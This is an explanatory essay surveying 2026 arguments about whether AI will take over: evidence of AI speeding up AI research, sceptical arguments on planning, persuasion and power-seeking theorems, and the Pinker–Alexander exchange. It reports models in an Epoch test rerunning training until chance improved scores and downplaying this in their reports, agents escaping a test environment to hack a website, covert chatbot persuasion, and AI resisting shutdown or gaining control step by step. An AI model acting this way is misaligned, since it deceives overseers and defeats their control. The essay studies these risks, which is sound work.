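In September 2026, a day after several Anthropic employees said that AI might kill billions of people within years, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport responded with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He writes that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligent machine, or even knows whether one is possible. He thinks it would take many technical breakthroughs, and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. Laboratories answer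 that their models will make the breakthroughs for them, but he says this repeats a story that futurists have told since the 1960s.

The age of the story is not evidence against it, and the essay doesn't explain which breakthroughs are missing or why AI could not help find them. One reader replied that within 2026 the best models had gone from scoring about 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, to solving it. Another answered that benchmarks test well-packaged knowledge rather than raw intelligence. A third reader went further than Newport and argued that superintelligence is impossible because mathematicians have proved that no machine can decide the truth of every logical statement. As far as anyone knows, no human can either, and a machine could be far better than people at science or strategy without being infallible.

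### AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence from 2026 bears on three claims that people often treat as one: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up is self-reinforcing, and that the process ends with AI far above human level. Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the later ones.

There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. From August to October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

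Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4 figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

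METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. This counts against the strong form of Vinding's view, because software at one company, Anthropic, seems to have improved faster without any similar change in the economy. But Anthropic still depends on the wider economy for a growing supply of chips.

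Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the finding but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased models are included.

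Speeding up research is also different from doing it alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

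Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how slow its method was. Even this improvement seems to have come from techniques it already knew. Fable's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports played this down or left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the published method in training did better, but still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI has trouble both having research ideas and carrying them out, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

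These results are compatible with METR's, because a model that can't run a research project may still save its researchers a great deal of time on code, data and experiments. But the results do mean that people at Anthropic were probably still supplying ideas and checking results in October, and those parts of the work could become the bottleneck.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

An intelligence explosion requires that faster progress produce models that speed up progress again. A company that doubles its pace and then stays at that pace has had a speed-up but not an explosion.

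Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers would need to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But finding better methods takes computers for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the number of computers is fixed, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast.

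Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and staff informally report about twelve times.

This calculation accounts for two of Thorstad's objections, bottlenecks and ideas that get harder to find, and both have a large effect. A tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress. Cotra also points out that progress would slow again if the help from AI stayed at ten times, since every discovery makes the next one harder.

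Cotra nevertheless thinks the help will probably keep growing because the models that provide it are improving, and a simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most worrying part of the assessment for someone who relies on Thorstad's argument, but outsiders can't easily judge it because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

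The published data cannot settle the matter. They show that one line on a graph became steeper for about a year, and in the table above, explosive growth and gradually slowing growth look almost the same at first. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about rapid acceleration from automated research, defined as progress more than three times as fast as before. Progress at Anthropic has probably not reached that rate. A second year in which the pace doubled again would be much stronger evidence than the first that the speed-up is self-reinforcing. It may be difficult to measure, however, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

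The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, shortened its timelines between August and November 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, who expected powerful AI soonest of the three, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

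They calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario they had published in 2025. Their forecast is therefore not independent of METR's evidence. If the assessment overestimated the acceleration, or if AI's share of it was much smaller than 80 percent, they would lose much of their reason for changing their minds.

### How far above human level

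None of the 2026 findings shows that AI will become far more intelligent than people. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the answer. AI companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but it is less clear how well the same methods teach models to decide what to research or judge whether a plan is wise.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this question to three AI researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). All three thought it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years. According to Zhang's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Patel also asked them what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036.

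Beren Millidge suggested that AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cope with the real world. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to poor judgement. Each new model seems astonishing on release and rather dull after some weeks of use, and this might happen many more times than people expect. Charlie O'Neill thought further progress might need an entirely new approach that today's models might be unable to invent. This is close to Newport's objection, but it explains why self-improvement could stall. AI might become extremely good at improving the current methods, but those methods might then reach their limit.

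Despite his doubts, Schulman thought that within three or four years AI might surpass the best human experts in all the thinking people do at a computer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel himself came to expect AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. These forecasts are for something much weaker than the singularity Thorstad rejects. AI could be better than every expert without being thousands of times more intelligent, so Thorstad's view of the singularity is compatible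 with Kokotajlo's forecast for 2029.

Carlsmith's argument requires only AI that beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, which is a weaker condition than explosive growth. A doubt about explosive growth can delay AI that meets this condition, but on its own it would have to be extremely strong to bring the probability of takeover this century below one percent. If the chance of an explosion by 2029 is 20 percent, as Erdil estimates, the chance of takeover following it would have to be below 5 percent, even if later explosions and takeovers without an explosion added nothing to the total.

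## Doubts that greater intelligence would bring lasting control

Someone can expect AI to surpass the best human experts soon and still put the chance of takeover below one percent. The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises came close to this position, because they mainly doubted that people would lose control.

Seizing power, keeping it permanently and killing everyone are different tasks, and a reason to think one is difficult may not apply to the others. A takeover means seizing power and keeping it permanently, whether or not anyone dies. A system that seized power but lost it to people a year later would therefore have caused a disaster but not a takeover.

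### Planning in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will become far better than people in many fields, but doubt that it will gain much of an advantage in long-range strategy. They reject the comparison between a superintelligence outplaying humanity and a chess program outplaying a grandmaster.

Chess has fixed rules and few legal moves, and a program can try a move, see what follows, and return to the same position to try another. A company or government planning ten years ahead has to deal with huge numbers of unpredictable people, and it gets only one try. Barak and Edelman compare such planning to weather forecasting. Complex models are much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks further out until they do no better than a rule of thumb.

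A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a forecaster's error starts at e and doubles every two days, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches L. This happens after t days, where

t = 2 × log₂(L/e)

If errors double every two days, someone whose starting error is a thousand times smaller can predict only about 20 days further ahead, because a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Barak and Edelman think that small differences in society now can also lead to very different futures, though they don't claim that society is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

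Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. But in the same data, the average score of company heads rises with company size, from about 0.4 for the smallest firms. Differences among people, who all have similar brains, may also be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

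The argument from chaos also gives more reason to think the future is hard to predict than to think it is hard to control. A pilot can land in gusty wind by correcting for each gust as it comes, without predicting it. Similarly, an AI system that noticed changes sooner than people and reacted faster could gain power without a ten-year plan. Unpredictability even gives it a reason to collect money and allies, which are useful whatever happens.

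One reader of the essay objected that AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. Another denied that scientists and engineers mainly do short-term work. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew whether it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. If AI can surpass people at that kind of research, it can surpass them at some long-range planning.

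Barak and Edelman expected training to be an obstacle too. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a reward when it succeeds. Suppose the reward comes only at the end, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. The system will then reach the reward in about 60 percent of ten-step attempts but only 0.6 percent of hundred-step attempts, so on long tasks it will rarely have a success to learn from. When they wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Companies have since used it to train agents that can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Those tasks are far shorter than a strategy lasting years, but the agents' success weakens the argument that training will fail on long tasks.

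### People with AI tools

Barak and Edelman's other main point is that an AI system trying to take control would have to beat people who use AI tools. These tools will do well-defined work, such as writing software or finding security flaws, without pursuing long-term aims.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser can explain how its recommendation would increase revenue or market share, and the executive can check the result. In the second, the AI chief executive might choose a strategy that nobody else can understand, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after considering a vast number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than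 finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it. People could therefore benefit from an AI system's discoveries without putting it in charge.

The history of chess is less encouraging. In the 1990s and 2000s, a human and a program playing together could consistently beat a program alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and became far stronger than its predecessors. They presume the human would now add nothing.

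Whether the same happens elsewhere may depend on speed. Grace compares people who are good at mental arithmetic with people who need a calculator. The first group may save money on groceries, where nobody bothers with a calculator, but they have no advantage when choosing a mortgage. By analogy, people with AI tools could keep up with an independent AI system in disputes over laws or factories, which take months, but they would be at a serious disadvantage in any contest that lasted only minutes.

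### Intelligence and the rest of society

Grace also argues that individual intelligence explains little of humanity's power. Modern geniuses live much like everyone else. Someone twice as clever as other people can't use technology that is twice as good, and at best earns a larger share of what society already makes. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more earlier work, not because he was smarter.

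An AI system somewhat smarter than any person would be no match for society as a whole. It would probably also work for an owner, who would sell its output and keep the money.

Grace compares AI systems with corporations, which already have the power of large groups. Grace considers three possible explanations for why people have largely kept corporations under control: they consist of humans who can restrain them, they are not intelligent enough, or they are not coherent enough. If one of these explanations is right, anyone making the argument about AI has to show that AI systems will be different in that respect.

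Some of Grace's readers tried to show this by pointing out that a corporation's employees have conflicting interests, may refuse to do something terrible, and tend to leak large conspiracies. Thousands of copies of one AI system, by contrast, might share the same goal and pass knowledge to one another directly. One reader imagined a Manhattan Project in which every worker had all of von Neumann's knowledge and skill.

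This reply accepts Grace's claim that power comes from large groups and adds that AI systems could form one. Grace guesses that they would be better than people at coordinating and at using humanity's knowledge. Whether they could take over then depends on the total amount of work they can do for their own ends. Grace thinks that AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. If the total grew slowly, people would have decades of practice in dealing with small attempts to gain power.

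Copies might also fail to cooperate. They would have different tasks and owners, and Bales notes that people might be able to offer a system something that would make it side with them. The comparison with corporations gives good reason to doubt that one brilliant system could take over, but much less reason to doubt that millions could.

### Failed attempts

A computational physicist who writes sceptically about AI risk pictures the problem as two targets, in what the physicist calls a bullseye framework. People who expect doom often say that safe goals are a tiny target in a huge space of possible goals, so developers will probably miss it. The physicist replies that the ability to conquer the world is also a tiny target. Eight billion general intelligences already exist, namely human beings, and none of them can do it. Combining the two targets gives four kinds of AI:

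| | Unable to conquer the world | Able to conquer the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not want to** | Flawed tool | Friendly superman |
| **Wants to** | Warning shot | Human extinction or enslavement |

The physicist expects AI to stay in the left-hand column for a very long time. People control nearly all resources, can live and fight without computers, and can delete a system at any point before it rebels. A system that rebels and fails will frighten people into spending more on safety and security. Waiting is also risky for a system, because a more capable rival with different goals may appear. Some systems may therefore rebel too early and make people more wary of the others.

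As the earlier example of fifty projects showed, many attempts can add up to a large risk even if each has only a 1 percent chance of success. But if each failure halves the next system's chance, the total risk stays below 2 percent however many systems try, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. The chance would fall like this only if human defences improved faster than AI. One critic replied that when an AI system fails to end the world, people build a more capable one. The physicist answered that the new system might face a thousand safe systems that are just as capable, and then its greater ability would not help it.

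In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that this incident helps explain why Jacob Coxon's warning, which had more than 150 million views within two days, spread so much further than earlier ones. People seem to pay attention when AI systems misbehave. But attention alone does not make the next attempt harder, and Forlini complains that Coxon named no project to shut down and proposed no new law.

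Another reader questioned how much a premature rebellion would help humanity. Suppose a system with a 10 percent chance of success attacks now because it expects stronger rivals soon. If those rivals are also hostile, humanity is in great danger even after the warning from a failed attack. If they are safe, humanity would probably have been fine without the warning. The warning makes a large difference only if it comes early enough to change how people build the rivals.

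Critics also doubt that AI is so unlikely to develop the ability to conquer the world. The physicist cites Bobby Fischer, a world chess champion who believed wild conspiracy theories, to show that brilliance can be narrow. But companies want AI to plan, negotiate, protect computers and run large organisations, and a system that can run a multinational company already has many of the skills it would need to take control. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost every kind of task, whereas a person usually improves in only a few fields at a time.

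One participant in this debate put the yearly chance of human extinction over the next decade at about one in a million. They reasoned that to take over, a system would need to be more capable than the other agents around it, including other AI systems, and that specialists will always be better than any single system in their own fields. Such competition makes a takeover by a single system less likely if abilities remain widely spread. It offers less protection if one laboratory gets far ahead of the others, or if the specialists cooperate.

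### Persuasion

An AI system without money or weapons might still gain power by persuading people to act for it. Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with this, citing the difficulty of talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The comparison is weak, because adults, unlike dogs and small children, can follow a complicated argument.

Conversations with chatbots can shift people's opinions, so persuasion is a more plausible route to influence than the dog and the toy suggest.

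The influence might also be hidden. A chatbot could argue against its users' view of some policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Other people can argue back against open persuasion, but they could not easily answer an effort they did not know about. Even a very small shift in opinion across a whole country could decide a close vote.

Persuading people to give up control is much harder than shifting their opinions. People lose much less by changing their minds about a policy than by surrendering authority, and colleagues, rules and rivals constrain officials. Officials might also have AI advisers arguing the other side. But later models may be more persuasive than today's, and nobody knows what the limit is.

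### When AI's gain is humanity's loss

Even if AI systems gain a great deal of power, people may not lose any. Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power by definition. But when a researcher cures cancer and becomes rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more than before. Instrumental convergence is a claim about the power to do things, so even if AI systems will seek power, a further argument is needed to show that people will lose it.

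Bales offers two such arguments. One is that a system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. This argument holds only for systems in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A system below the zone is too weak to dominate people, and a system above it can do the work better itself and has little to fear from them. The zone may not exist, since any system strong enough to dominate people may also be strong enough to ignore them.

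The other argument is that a system that wanted ever more land, energy and materials could leave people without enough to live on, even if they were neither useful nor dangerous to it. This argument does not depend on the zone described above, but it requires goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, and Bales considers the arguments for expecting such goals speculative.

AI would also have to gain more from force than from trade. War harms even the winner, and people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. They might also ally with some AI systems against others. A system that wanted something from people might therefore do better to trade for it. But alliances require several powerful AI systems, while trade might protect people best if there were only one. Bales cites research which found that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that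 trade among many can make it more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner.

Many of these obstacles disappear if people hand over power willingly. Barak and Edelman think it unlikely that a sensible board would trust an AI chief executive blindly, and Grace points out that AI is risky to employ while nobody can verify its values. But the board never has to make that choice, because control can pass in small steps, as in the gradual handover described earlier. The board can take an AI adviser's recommendation, see that it works, and take the next one, until nobody left at the company can judge the advice. If the systems then successfully resisted replacement, the handover would become a takeover. By then they would already hold the positions that a rebel system would have to fight for.

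### Keeping control

A takeover also has to last, and no human empire has lasted forever. If a ruling AI system had a 1 percent chance of being overthrown each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and a 0.004 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. Someone who assigns a high probability to AI seizing power could therefore assign a much lower one to permanent disempowerment.

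However, the chance of overthrow would probably change over time. Human rulers grow old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who can change sides. An AI system that could copy itself and run its own factories would have neither weakness, so its position might become safer every year. It would be most vulnerable early on, while it still needed people to make its chips and maintain its power stations. If another AI system overthrew it, people might be no better off.

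Bales suggests that disempowerment might be temporary for a different reason. A system could dominate people while it was in the Goldilocks zone, then leave them alone once it became too strong to need or fear them. Even then, people might not regain control of the future. In one of Bales's scenarios, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and builds a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation where people have no say. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, and a forecaster's answer could change their estimate a good deal.

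### Killing everyone

After Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone within five years, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) published a rebuttal, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and couldn't simply be unplugged, somebody would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He considers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) the best attempt, but finds that part of it unconvincing. He thinks people who predict doom underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works. The journalist Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, agrees that most of them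 know very little about the fields from which they expect the disaster to come.

People would be extremely hard to wipe out. In an earlier essay, Marcus pointed out that Covid killed only about one person in a thousand. Humans have the largest geographic range of any mammal, according to The Conversation's *Will humans go extinct?*, and live in deserts, tundra and rainforest and on remote islands. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) adds that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in all these environments and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves.

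According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, one of the three explicit premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Many people who worry about AI don't rely on extinction. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but more disagreement about whether extinction would follow. A system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep people alive. Lawfare's review of the book concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, which is closer to the question of takeover.

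Marcus's essay is also mainly about the near future. He doubts machines will try to take over "anytime soon", but presumes they will eventually become superintelligent. Even if he is right that AI will not kill everyone by 2030, the chance of a takeover by 2100 could still be well above one percent.

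## Doubts that AI systems would seek power or go unchecked

An AI system's ability to take control matters only if some system tries to. Many sceptics doubt that any would. Others expect people to see the danger in time and stop it, whatever goals the systems have. Someone who holds either view strongly enough can put the probability of takeover below one percent while still expecting machines to become far more intelligent than people.

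### Power as a means

The case for expecting AI systems to seek power rests on two theses. The instrumental convergence thesis, as Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012, holds that certain means would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, a machine could become highly intelligent without ever coming to care about people, and it would still find resources such as their computers useful.

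The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and some philosophers doubt even that. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding ways to reach a goal. In an objection that Bales and colleagues discuss, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think a machine would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, including the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. They also think this reflection would push the machine towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection.

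In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but disputes how much follows from that. Money would help him with many things, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents with several goals do not always sacrifice the others to get something useful. Those that do pursue power usually stop well short of ruling the world. Most people like to be paid every month, a few rob banks, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. The argument for takeover therefore needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic goal pursuit". This is the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

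People usually defend this claim by arguing that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad agrees that they will fail to some degree, but argues that a wrong goal can be harmless, as it would be in a system that valued green tea slightly too highly. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything people would lose.

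The known failures are much milder. One agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that very simple systems made many of these mistakes, and that language models understand a great deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

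That answer shows that the model could predict what people would want. It is weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task, with real tools and a reward for finishing. People also often know something is wrong and do it anyway.

### What the theorems prove

Because informal arguments have left many people unconvinced, some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the most influential result in 2021. They model an agent that moves between a limited number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

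Power(s) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward in s itself. γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. E is an average over all the rewards the states might have. If the agent's best plan is to move to one state and stay there, the formula reduces to the average reward per step of the best state it can reach.

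Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or go through a door into a room with two resting places. Being off and the two resting places have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in an unknown order, and the doorway has none. Being off has a power of 2, the average of the three rewards. The doorway has a power of about 2.7, because the agent can pick the better of the two places inside. Switching off is best in only two of the six ways to assign the rewards. With 99 resting places, it would be best in one case out of a hundred.

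Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one state offers all of another's options and more, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour that state as favour the other. Since being off leaves an agent no options, they infer that most agents would resist shutdown. They also conjecture that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post about earlier results, Turner softened a claim because one link between power and instrumental convergence was partly true by definition.

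Thorstad, who had already criticised such results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), thinks the theorem is very far from showing that AI would take over. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, so even an agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity will seek it. Keeping options open also doesn't obviously require ending human control. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to deal with.

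Thorstad also describes a trick that ought to work if the theorem applied to real agents. Developers would replace the off state with Dreamland, a large closed network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the rewards favour going there, so developers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about it. But an intelligent agent would presumably notice that a thousand ways of counting sheep are hardly better than being off. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relies on that number.

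### Counting goals

Thorstad's last objection applies far beyond this theorem. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could list many other things he might do to her, such as blackmail or murder, and point out that most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But his upbringing did not give him values at random, so this does not mean that he narrowly avoided becoming one, and a longer list would not make him more dangerous.

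A counting argument relies on the inference that Thorstad rejects. On this argument, training will probably produce a dangerous goal because far more possible goals would lead to dangerous behaviour than to safe behaviour. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), focusing mainly on the fear that a system will behave well during training only to gain power later. They point out that a similar argument would show that neural networks can't generalise.

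For example, suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using a thousand labelled photographs, and then sees a hundred new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the new photographs, and all are compatible with a perfect score on the old ones. Fewer than one in a quadrillion of these labellings get at least ninety of the new photographs right. Someone who only counted labellings would expect the network to do no better than chance, but trained networks often label new photographs very accurately.

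Belrose and Pope remove one reason to expect dangerous goals, but their argument alone is not a reason to expect safe ones. Networks learn well because training strongly favours some solutions over others, and nobody knows which goals it favours in a very capable agent. An agent might learn to want a high score as easily as it learns to want to do what the user meant, and both goals would earn the same reward as long as somebody checked the work properly.

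Bales and colleagues think both sides should pay more attention to the goals that future systems are likely to have, given their training material and their developers' intentions. Gallow's sceptical results, like the arguments he criticises, assume that a machine's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, so they have the same weakness.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction. Carlsmith disputes a central part of this case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), arguing that even AI systems with very alien motives could follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If he is right, developers do not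 have to reproduce human values exactly.

### Goals that stop short of control

Grace doubts that AI systems will pursue their goals in the extreme way that makes almost any goal dangerous. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could agree on red cubes. But if each pursues their goal as far as possible and there is not enough energy for both, they will fight over the energy. An agent that always did whatever best served a single aim would often have a reason to control everything.

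Real AI systems need not pursue their goals to extremes. Grace imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest turns the heating on and off, and a better one also opens the windows. Only the most extreme would pay for research, try to influence the owner's culture and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Companies have good reasons to build systems far less extreme than that. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and a system that pursued its goal too zealously would cause expensive surprises well before it threatened the world.

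One reply is that a system with confused goals will gradually make itself more consistent, because confusion makes it worse at getting what it wants. Grace answers with the example of a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The system notices an inconsistency in how it ranks oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Some changes would make it more consistent, but the general argument does not show how fast that would happen or where it would end.

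In 2022 Grace also thought it possible that there would be little demand for systems that try to bring about outcomes rather than turn a request into text or a picture. This now looks unlikely, since companies compete to sell agents. The point about predictable employees has held up better, because a customer who buys an agent to write software still doesn't want it to do anything else.

An AI system that cares only about today's task has little reason to begin a plan that will take years, just as someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess has little reason to spend that time earning money for better training. Grace also sees limited economic demand for systems with goals a century away. However, a short deadline does not stop a system from taking a harmful shortcut, and some companies will want agents that can run a project for years.

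Grace's other main doubt is about how bad the goals would be. People's values differ, so an AI system whose values were slightly off might be no worse than a stranger with power. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile. If boredom were left out, for example, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace compares this to leaving the nose off a drawing of a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but a network trained on many photographs hardly ever does. A machine that learned values from enough examples might likewise get them nearly right. Grace makes an important exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its developers want, because its real goals could be almost anything.

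These are good reasons to think that a typical AI system would not try to take over. But the standard argument requires only that some do, and many small chances can add up, as the earlier example of fifty projects showed. A very low estimate based on motive alone therefore has to account for even the most unusual systems that anyone builds.

### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known argument in 2026 about whether AI systems would want power was between the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, which is different from wanting something. He wrote that people often want to dominate one another because they are products of natural selection, a competitive process. Since engineers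 design machines, he saw no reason for a machine to inherit that desire.

Pinker put this more sharply in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* objected that he had not understood instrumental convergence. They argued that a system could seek power without any lust for it, because power would be useful for its other goals.

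On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that such debates reward clever put-downs instead of truth, and that bets should be about predictions people can check, not about who wins over an audience. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also repeated that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

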